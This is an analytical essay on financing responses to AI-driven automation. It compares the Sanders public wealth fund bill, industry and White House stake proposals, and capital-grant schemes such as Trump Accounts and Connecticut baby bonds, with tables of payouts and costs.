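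The commission could still choose to sell. The LPE Project, a network of law and political economy scholars, argues in a post that the fund's stake is so large that it could sell shares regularly without losing influence. But selling a twentieth of its holdings each year would cut the stake from 50% to 30% in ten years. The fund would probably still be the largest shareholder, but it could no longer block much on its own.

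Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, which they do until January 2027. The bill will lapse then, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it. The Congressional Research Service says companies or their shareholders might challenge it as unconstitutional if it became law.

### What the White House and the companies have proposed

President Trump ordered the Treasury and Commerce departments to plan a national wealth fund in 2025. In June 2026 he warmed to the idea of the government taking small stakes in AI companies, describing the arrangement as almost "a partnership with the American public". Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that people in the industry had discussed stakes of 1% to 5%. Companies would give up these stakes voluntarily, whereas Sanders would make the transfer compulsory.

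*Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* (Mueller, 2026) describes a disagreement in Trump's cabinet over who should own the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, individual investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. The White House had released no details by July, so the public doesn't know who would vote the shares.

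The nearest precedent is Intel. In 2025 the government turned $8.9 billion of promised grants into a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker, without board seats. The blogger betterthanrandom notes in *Wind of change* that the shares have since risen almost sixfold. The gain belongs to the Treasury, and households have received nothing directly, so the arrangement is closer to state ownership of a firm than to a public fund.

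OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund as a way to start a conversation. The fund would invest both in AI companies and in firms that use AI, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The paper leaves open where the money would come from, as Gardels points out in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested elsewhere that companies above a certain size hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year. If the fund kept all of them, it would own 20% of each company after about 9 years and half after about 27.

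In a smaller plan that emerged over the summer, Altman reportedly suggested that every leading American AI developer give 5% of its shares to a national fund modeled on Alaska's. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Sam Altman Floats Plan to Give US Govt 5% OpenAI Stake* values OpenAI's part at about $42.6 billion and says Congress would probably have to approve the plan. Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of joining, according to Tom's Hardware. Altman later said that reports of the offer contained "a lot of inaccuracies" but did not say which parts were wrong (Smillie, 2026).

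Anthropic has been more cautious about sovereign wealth funds than its critics and supporters suggest. Its *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) includes them in a collection of other people's ideas that don't necessarily represent the company's position, though Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the industry leaders who have proposed such a fund. Anthropic's June 2026 framework (Anthropic, 2026) lists the funds as one option if unemployment rises above historical peaks, but the company says it isn't ready to advocate specific policies for that case. It does support individual capital accounts now, partly funded with shares in AI companies. The bill also cites Elon Musk, but his "universal high income" is a government check and doesn't involve a fund.

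The table compares what these stakes would be worth. The middle row applies the 5% plan to the companies covered by the Sanders bill. His office's estimate implies that those companies are worth $14 trillion together.

| Stake | Total value | Value per American | Yearly payment at 5% | Yearly payment at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of all the companies in the Sanders bill | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,020 | $610 |
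| 5% of the same companies | $700 billion | $2,050 | $100 | $61 |
| 5% of OpenAI alone | $42.6 billion | $125 | $6 | $4 |

A 5% stake would therefore pay very little unless AI companies became many times more valuable than they are now. Altman has also suggested giving every citizen an allotment of computing, as AI tokens they could use, sell or donate, according to Quartz. The income of people who sold their tokens would depend on the price of AI services, which could fall sharply just as AI became most useful.

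### What a fund can pay each year

To keep its share of national wealth, a fund has to grow as fast as the economy. Its managers can therefore pay out only *r* minus *g* percent of its assets each year, where *r* is the return on capital and *g* is the growth rate. The table shows the payments from a fund that owns 20% of all wealth and earns the average return, in a year when average household income is $100,000.

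| Case | Payout, % of assets | Size of the fund, in years of national income | Payout, % of national income | Payment per household | Tax on all capital income that would raise as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day case | 3% | 1.2 | 3.6% | $3,600 | 12% |
| Automated case with ordinary returns | 2% | 3.8 | 7.6% | $7,600 | 8% |
| Automated case with high returns | 10% | 0.63 | 6.3% | $6,300 | 6.7% |

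An average household has two and a half people, so the payments come to about $1,440, $3,040 and $2,530 per person. In the automated cases, a household with average pay and no capital would get more from the fund than the $5,000 it earns from work, but its total income would still be about an eighth of the average.

Whether that is enough to live on depends on how rich the country has become. If average income were ten times today's, the payment with ordinary returns would be $76,000 per household. Reaching that income would take about 78 years at 3% annual growth, but less than 13 years at 20%.

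The more capital a public fund owns, the more it can pay out, up to a limit. A fund that owned all the capital in the country could pay out only 38% of national income with ordinary returns and 32% with high returns, because the rest has to go into new machines. To give every household a fifth of average income, the fund would need to own 53% of all wealth with ordinary returns or 63% with high returns.

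As the last column of the table shows, a modest tax on capital income could finance the same payments, so supporters of a fund have to explain why it is the better choice. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that after full automation only policies that spread capital, or the income from it, would do much to reduce inequality, and it includes both a fund and a basic income financed by taxing capital among them. Unlike the tax, a fund doesn't reduce what private savers earn on the next dollar they invest, and it carries shareholder votes. Its disadvantage is that a government has to acquire the capital first.

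A fixed payout rate could also turn out to be far too high or too low. Norway's 3% happens to equal *r* minus *g* in the present-day case, but a fund that paid the 5% in Sanders's bill would shrink relative to the economy, as a charitable foundation that spends 5% a year does. With returns of 30% and growth of 20%, a 5% payout would be half of what the fund could afford.

### How long it takes to own a fifth

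Suppose a government pays a fixed share of national income into the fund each year, and the fund reinvests everything until it owns 20% of all wealth. Alternatively, the government could take 40% of every estate in shares, with the fund paying out *r* minus *g* from the start. The calculation assumes that a thirtieth of private wealth passes through estates each year, that there are no exemptions or avoidance, and that total wealth stays at a fixed multiple of national income in each case.

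| How the fund grows | Present-day case | Automated case with ordinary returns | Automated case with high returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of national income a year | 51 years | 108 years | 20 years |
| 3% of national income a year | 26 years | 63 years | 11 years |
| 40% of every estate, in shares | 17 years | 17 years | 17 years |

Saving out of national income is slowest with ordinary returns, because a fifth of all wealth is then worth almost four years of income and the fund's returns barely outpace growth. The estate tax takes a fraction of existing wealth, so it works at the same speed in every case. Exemptions or a lower flow of inheritances would slow it a good deal. If only 1.8% of wealth changed hands each year, as in the present-day case, the tax would take 31 years.

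Borrowing the money to buy shares is much less attractive. Zuckerman reports that economists on the left and right warn that any fund the US government set up would add to its debt, because it runs a deficit. If the government borrowed $7 trillion at 4% and earned 5%, it would have $70 billion a year left after interest, or about $205 per American. It would lose money whenever returns fell below 4%.

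A tax paid in shares avoids this, but even Sanders's $7 trillion is only about 4% of the roughly $180 trillion that American households own. It would approach a fifth of national wealth only if AI companies outgrew everything else.

### Who controls the votes

Under the Sanders bill, the public would own half of each company, but seven commissioners would decide how to vote its shares. If one party controlled both houses of Congress, its leaders would draw up every list of nominees. The president could remove commissioners only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct, but in 2025 President Trump dismissed members of several commissions with similar protection. The bill requires the commission to publish its votes every quarter and forbids it from coordinating the conduct of competing companies.

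Norway avoids most of this danger by holding small stakes, but a fund that can't steer companies also can't let the public slow AI down, as Sanders wants. A legislature can already restrict AI by law without owning shares. Ownership would also let the fund block decisions that are legal but unpopular, and whether that is an advantage depends on trust in the commissioners. If the main goal is money, the fund could hold non-voting shares.

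A government that owns AI companies also has a reason to regulate them less strictly. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that a stake in OpenAI would give the government a financial interest in whether to limit the release of one of the company's models. Zuckerman suspects that the companies want this protection.

The worry is overstated for small stakes, because the government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. Of every $100 in profit from a company that pays the full rate, a 5% stake would raise the government's share from $21 to about $25. But a 50% stake would raise it to about $60, and households that receive a yearly check from AI companies may care more about those companies' profits than about corporate tax, even when the sums are the same.

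Quartz reports that some people consider such stakes a disguised bailout. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing company, but Congress could still use other money for a rescue, and voters whose payments depended on that company might demand one.

### Investing only in AI companies

Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the public would still bear half of any fall in their value. If the companies' value halved, the $1,000 payment would fall to $500. The Congressional Research Service compares the AI boom with the canal and railway manias of the nineteenth century, which ended in crashes even though the technologies lasted.

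The best argument for concentrating a public fund in AI shares is that it works as insurance. The fund would pay most if machines take over work, when people need the money most, and least if wages hold up. But this works only if AI developers keep the gains. If competition makes AI a cheap commodity, labor's share of income could still collapse while the profits went to chipmakers, landowners and the firms that use AI. A fund that owned a slice of all capital would pay in either case, which is a good reason to prefer OpenAI's diversified version or to let Sanders's fund swap its shares for others over time.

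Most countries have no large AI companies that they could tax in shares. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* observes that it makes no difference to inequality within such a country whether the gains from AI go to foreigners or to AI systems that own themselves, because its people get none of them either way. These countries would have to buy shares abroad, as Norway does, but few have Norway's oil money. Britain's sovereign AI venture fund, which started in 2026, has £500 million, or about £7 per person.

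### Weaker investment

A tax on existing shares can't discourage past investment, but the Sanders bill would also tax every new share. The investor Mark Cuban has questioned what a public stake would be worth once AI companies raise hundreds of billions of dollars more, according to Digital Today. The bill would keep the public's half from shrinking by requiring a company to give the fund one new share for each one it issues to anyone else, so private owners would bear the whole cost.

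Suppose a company worth $1 trillion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $100 billion from new investors and is then worth $1.1 trillion. The fund still owns half, or $550 billion, and the new investors own $100 billion. That leaves $450 billion for the old private owners, who had $500 billion before. They gain only if each new dollar adds more than two dollars to the company's value, so they would turn down many good projects. Giving shares to employees would also cost them twice as much. Projects that the company finances from its own profits don't have this problem, because the fund then bears half the cost and gets half the gain.

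New companies would also face the tax once their AI sales passed $200 million, so anyone backing a start-up would expect to lose half of it if it succeeded. Critics quoted in The Center Square predict that AI companies would move abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters but kept its managers or most of its shareholders, but it could not stop founders from starting companies abroad. Exempting new investment from the tax would remove much of the damage, but the public's stake would then shrink as companies grew.

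### Raids on the fund

Governments that need cash are tempted to spend large public funds. Alaska's experience suggests that constitutional protection can preserve a fund's capital without securing the payments to residents. Legislators have left the principal alone for half a century, but the dividend has fallen to $1,000 even though the fund has grown, because the state has no income tax and needs the money for its budget. Residents also benefit from spending on schools and roads, but a family that relied on the dividend would have lost most of it within three years.

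In an automated economy, many families would rely on a public fund. They would have more reason than Alaskans to vote against cuts, if their votes still counted. The Sanders bill gives them little legal protection, since it only authorizes Congress to spend the 5% and lets Congress choose between checks and services. A later Congress could also repeal the fund with an ordinary law. Shares that people hold in their own names would be harder to take back, though people could more easily sell or lose them.

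## Giving every person capital of their own

A capital grant is capital that the state gives a person to own, at birth or in early adulthood. Suppose Gina receives a grant of $100,000 and Hugo has an equal claim on a public fund. In the present-day case, each can spend $3,000 a year and still keep pace with the economy. But Gina can also sell her shares to open a restaurant, lose them in a bad investment or leave them to her daughter. Hugo can't sell his claim, and it ends when he dies. However, a legislature can cut Hugo's dividend more easily than it can take Gina's shares.

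### From Paine to Piketty

Thomas Paine, the pamphleteer of the American Revolution, proposed a grant of this kind in *Agrarian Justice* (1797). Everyone would receive £15 at 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50, and a 10% tax on inheritances would pay for both. Paine argued that the earth had once belonged to everyone, so landowners owed something to people without land. He thought £15 would buy a cow and the tools to farm a few acres.

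The British economist James Meade linked the idea to automation in *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964). He feared that automated industries would need few workers, leaving a handful of very rich owners and a mass of badly paid people, many of them servants. One of his remedies was a lifetime receipts tax, which would encourage the rich to leave property to people who had little.

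Later writers returned to a fixed sum for everyone. In *The Stakeholder Society* (1999), the American legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott proposed giving each young citizen $80,000, funded by a 2% annual wealth tax. Recipients could spend the money as they liked and would repay it with interest at death if they had enough left. In *Inequality* (2015), the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed a minimum inheritance for everyone on reaching adulthood, funded by a lifetime receipts tax.

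Piketty's version is much larger. Everyone would receive €120,000 at 25, about 60% of average wealth in Europe. A wealth tax would fund most of this, and higher inheritance taxes would fund the rest. Heirs would still receive much more than others, according to a summary of his talk at Markus' Academy, an online seminar at Princeton University. People in the top tenth now inherit €1 million on average and would receive €600,000 under the plan.

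Piketty rejects the objection that such a transfer would discourage saving. He says people made the same objection a century ago to shifting wealth from the top tenth to the 40% below it, and that they were wrong. This precedent is a poor guide to an automated economy, because much of the middle class's wealth came from saving out of pay, and the people who receive these grants might not have any pay.

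### Accounts for children

Britain tried a small version of this. Every child born between September 2002 and January 2, 2011 got a Child Trust Fund, a tax-free account with at least £250 from the government (HMRC, *Almost 430,000 young people urged to claim their cash*, 2023). The owner can take the money out at 18. In 2011 the government replaced the scheme with accounts called Junior ISAs (National Audit Office, *Investigation into Child Trust Funds*, 2023).

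Many Child Trust Fund owners have never collected their money. ClearScore's *How to find a Child Trust Fund* reports that about 3.8 million accounts had matured by April 2026, and 827,000 of them, or 22%, were still unclaimed. The average matured account held £2,310. Some owners had only recently turned 18, but AJ Bell's *Government urges 758,000 young people to come forward* reports that, a year earlier, well over half of the unclaimed money had been available for more than twelve months. Over 27,000 unclaimed accounts held at least £10,000 at that time. HM Treasury thinks many young people don't know they have an account.

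Since July 2023, Connecticut has invested $3,200 for every baby born in the state whose birth is covered by Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The Connecticut Office of the Treasurer's *CT Baby Bonds Turns Two* (2025) reports that the fund covers more than 33,000 children and holds $485 million. The office expects each share to grow to between $11,000 and $24,000, depending on when the owner takes the money out between the ages of 18 and 30. Owners can spend it on a home or a business in Connecticut, on education or training, or on a retirement account. They must first take a financial literacy course, according to Westfair Online. No owner will reach 18 before 2041, so there is no evidence yet of how they will use the money.

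The United States began its own scheme, Trump Accounts, in July 2026. The government deposits $1,000 for citizens born from 2025 through 2028, and any child under 18 can have an account. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump Accounts* (2026) sets out the main rules:

- Families and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year.
- Until the year the child turns 18, the money has to stay in cheap index funds of American shares, and families generally can't withdraw it.
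- After that, most withdrawals before the age of 59½ carry a 10% penalty as well as income tax. College costs and up to $10,000 toward a first home are among the exceptions.

Charities can add money too, but their gifts are exempt from the yearly limit only if they choose recipients solely by birth year and place, not by family need. Michael Dell, founder of the computer company Dell, and his wife Susan have promised $6.25 billion for 25 million children, or $250 each.

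Since October 2026 the Treasury has opened accounts automatically, but a parent still has to claim the account and request the $1,000 separately, according to the IRS's *Trump Accounts*. This second step has held up most of the grants. By early December there were nearly 70 million accounts, but only about 1.7 million children, a quarter of those eligible, had received the deposit, according to a *Wall Street Journal* calculation reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). More than 27 million accounts held any money, about $330 on average. Connecticut enrolls children without requiring anything of their parents, which is the better design for reaching families who own nothing.

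In an Oklahoma experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen newborns $1,000 in a college savings account. The children's parents came to expect more education for them and planned further ahead, according to *The Problem with Trump Accounts* (Mahoney and Shaw, 2025). That is encouraging in today's economy, but in an automated one, higher hopes for college would do little for a child's income.

The German Council of Economic Experts proposes a subsidized long-term investment account with automatic enrollment for everyone who works. Savers who don't choose a fund would get a simple one that adjusts its investments to their age, and low earners would get extra support. This is more a subsidy for saving than a grant, and it would miss people without jobs. The Council also wants to link the account to a planned retirement account for young people, which would fit an automated economy better.

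### Spending it all at 25

Paine meant his cow to help a young person start earning. Without wages, the grant would have to provide most of a living. Suppose everyone gets half of average wealth at 25 in the automated case with ordinary returns. The average household has $1.9 million, or $950,000 for each of two adults, so the grant is $475,000. Ivan spends all of his within a few years. Even if he then saved every dollar of average pay for 40 years, his wealth relative to other people's would recover to only about a third of its old level.

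Lawmakers could protect him in several ways, and each takes away some of what makes the grant his own:

- **Locking the capital.** Ivan could spend 2% a year, or $9,500, and the rest would keep pace with the economy. He couldn't buy a house with it or pay for an urgent operation. The law would also have to void loans against the shares, because otherwise he could borrow their full value and let the lender take them. He would be little better off than with a public fund's dividend, except that he could leave the shares to his children.
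- **Approving certain uses.** Connecticut's list suits an economy with jobs. Without them, training, an ordinary house and a new firm could all be poor investments, and only the retirement account would reliably keep Ivan an owner.
- **Charging a penalty.** The American 10% penalty costs as much as about two years of returns at 5%, but only about five months of returns at 30%. A person in a hurry would pay it.
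- **Paying in installments.** The state could pay an eighth of average wealth at 25, 35, 45 and 55. If everyone lives to 80, this costs the same each year as a single grant, and a mistake at 25 loses only a quarter of the money. But people who would have invested the whole sum lose the early returns. To them, the installments are worth 77% as much as one payment with ordinary returns and 44% as much with high returns.

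Locking part of the grant seems the best compromise. If half stayed locked, Ivan would always have $4,750 a year, nearly twice average pay, and he could still take a risk with the other half. The right fraction depends on how rich the country is. In a richer country, a smaller locked part could provide enough income, and people could do as they liked with the rest.

Locking up a grant doesn't protect its owner from low returns. The index funds in Trump Accounts prevent reckless bets and would give shares to many families that have none. Trammell notes that 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022. But these funds exclude private companies, where he expects some of the fastest growth. A grant worth half of average wealth would fall to about 27% of the average after 30 years if it earned 2 percentage points a year less than other capital and its owner spent the same fraction of it each year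 as other owners.

### When rich parents add money

Suppose two newborns each receive $1,000. The first child's family adds nothing, and the second's adds $5,000 at the start of every year until the child is 18. With a 5% annual return, the first child has about $2,400 at 18 and the second has about $150,000.

Figures from both supporters and critics of Trump Accounts need some care. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Trump Accounts Give the Next Generation a Jump Start on Saving* (2025) estimates that the account of a baby born in 2026 could hold $303,800 by age 18. The $1,000 federal deposit alone would have to earn 37% a year to reach that, so the estimate must include large family contributions. Connecticut's treasurer, Erick Russell, predicts that a wealthy child would have $150,000 at 30 and a poor one $2,500. But his office's projection for baby bonds implies growth of about 7% a year,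 and at that rate the two children would have about $417,000 and $7,600. That is a gap of 55 to 1, close to the 60 to 1 in his prediction.

Cutting the contribution limit would do little to narrow this gap, because the rich parents could put the $5,000 into an ordinary account and lose only the tax break. Suppose tax takes 23.8% of the returns every year in an ordinary account, and 24% of the gain on withdrawal from a Trump Account. The table shows what the parents' contributions are worth after tax when the child is 18, ignoring penalties.

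| Yearly return | Ordinary account | Trump Account |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $131,000 | $134,000 |
| 30% | $1.07 million | $1.86 million |

The tax break hardly matters at today's returns. At returns of 30% it would be worth a great deal, although an investor who holds shares without selling can postpone most of the tax in an ordinary account too. A limit on contributions would therefore matter more in a fast-growing economy, and parents would lose only a tax advantage. To narrow the underlying gap between rich and poor children, the state would have to tax parents' gifts or give poor children more, as Connecticut does. Taxing gifts limits what parents can do for their own children, and many people care more about that freedom than about their own spending.

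### A grant fixed in dollars

Lawmakers often set a grant as a fixed sum of money. The table shows what happens to a grant that starts at half of average wealth and then rises only with prices.

| Case | After 10 years, share of average wealth | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Present-day case | 41% | 34% |
| Automated case with ordinary returns | 37% | 28% |
| Automated case with high returns | 8% | 1.3% |

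If the economy grows 20% a year, a grant that isn't tied to growth becomes almost worthless relative to the economy within one generation, and a person who turns 25 a decade later gets a stake one-sixth as large. Depositing the money at birth helps because it then earns the same returns as other capital, but a fixed $1,000 deposit still buys a smaller share of the economy for children born later.

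Tying the grant to average wealth would solve this, but someone would have to measure average wealth every year, including the value of private companies. Tying it to national income would be easier but less accurate while the wealth-income ratio is changing, as it might during automation. The state could avoid both problems by giving each person a fixed fraction of a fund that holds all kinds of capital. A person who turned 25 during a crash would get less money but the same share of the economy. Indexing restricts legislators rather than recipients, because legislators would have to finance a grant that grew automatically even when they would rather spend the money on schools or defense.

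### What half of average wealth would cost

This estimate assumes that adult life runs from 20 to 80 and the population is steady, so one adult in sixty turns 25 each year. Each person who turns 25 receives half of the average wealth per adult. The yearly cost is therefore 1/120 of all private wealth, or 0.83%, in every case. The last column assumes that the state instead deposits enough at birth to produce the same grant at 25, and the deposit earns the average return untaxed.

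| Case | Grant at 25 | Yearly cost, % of national income | Inheritance flow, % of national income | Yearly cost if invested at birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present-day case | $150,000 | 5% | 10.8% | 2.4% |
| Automated case with ordinary returns | $475,000 | 15.8% | 34.2% | 9.8% |
| Automated case with high returns | $79,000 | 2.6% | 5.7% | 0.4% |

The grant costs 46% of the inheritance flow in all three cases, because both are fixed fractions of wealth. If a thirtieth of wealth changed hands each year, as it might without wages, the grant would cost 25% of the flow. A 25% inheritance tax could then pay for the whole program if nobody avoided it and there were no exemptions. Current taxes fall far short of that. In the present-day case, an average tax rate of 3% on inheritances would pay for a grant of less than $10,000.

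A yearly wealth tax of 0.83% on everyone would also cover the cost. If only the richest tenth of Americans paid, the rate would have to be 1.4%, since they hold 59% of the country's wealth. This supports Piketty's choice to rely mainly on a wealth tax, though such a tax is more likely to discourage saving.

Investing at birth costs the state more than the size of the deposit suggests, especially when returns are high, because the state would have earned the same returns if it had kept the money. The first recipients would also wait 25 years, and automation might arrive before then. If the state borrows the money, the country gains no capital. The Congressional Research Service points out that the $1,000 deposits add as much to the national debt as to children's savings.

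In the automated cases, the cost also depends on what recipients do with their shares. If growth depends on reinvestment and recipients sold all their shares to spend the money, growth would fall by about 0.8 percentage points, from 3% to 2.2% with ordinary returns. If they kept the shares, growth would not change. A partial lock would therefore protect growth as well as people like Ivan.

These costs leave out people who are already over 25 when the program starts, so a 40-year-old who had just lost a job to a machine would get nothing. Giving every adult the same grant at once would mean transferring half of all private wealth, or three years of national income in the present-day case and nine and a half in the automated case with ordinary returns. A government could instead start with a smaller sum for everyone and raise it over time, which would help older people sooner but leave each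 young person with less.
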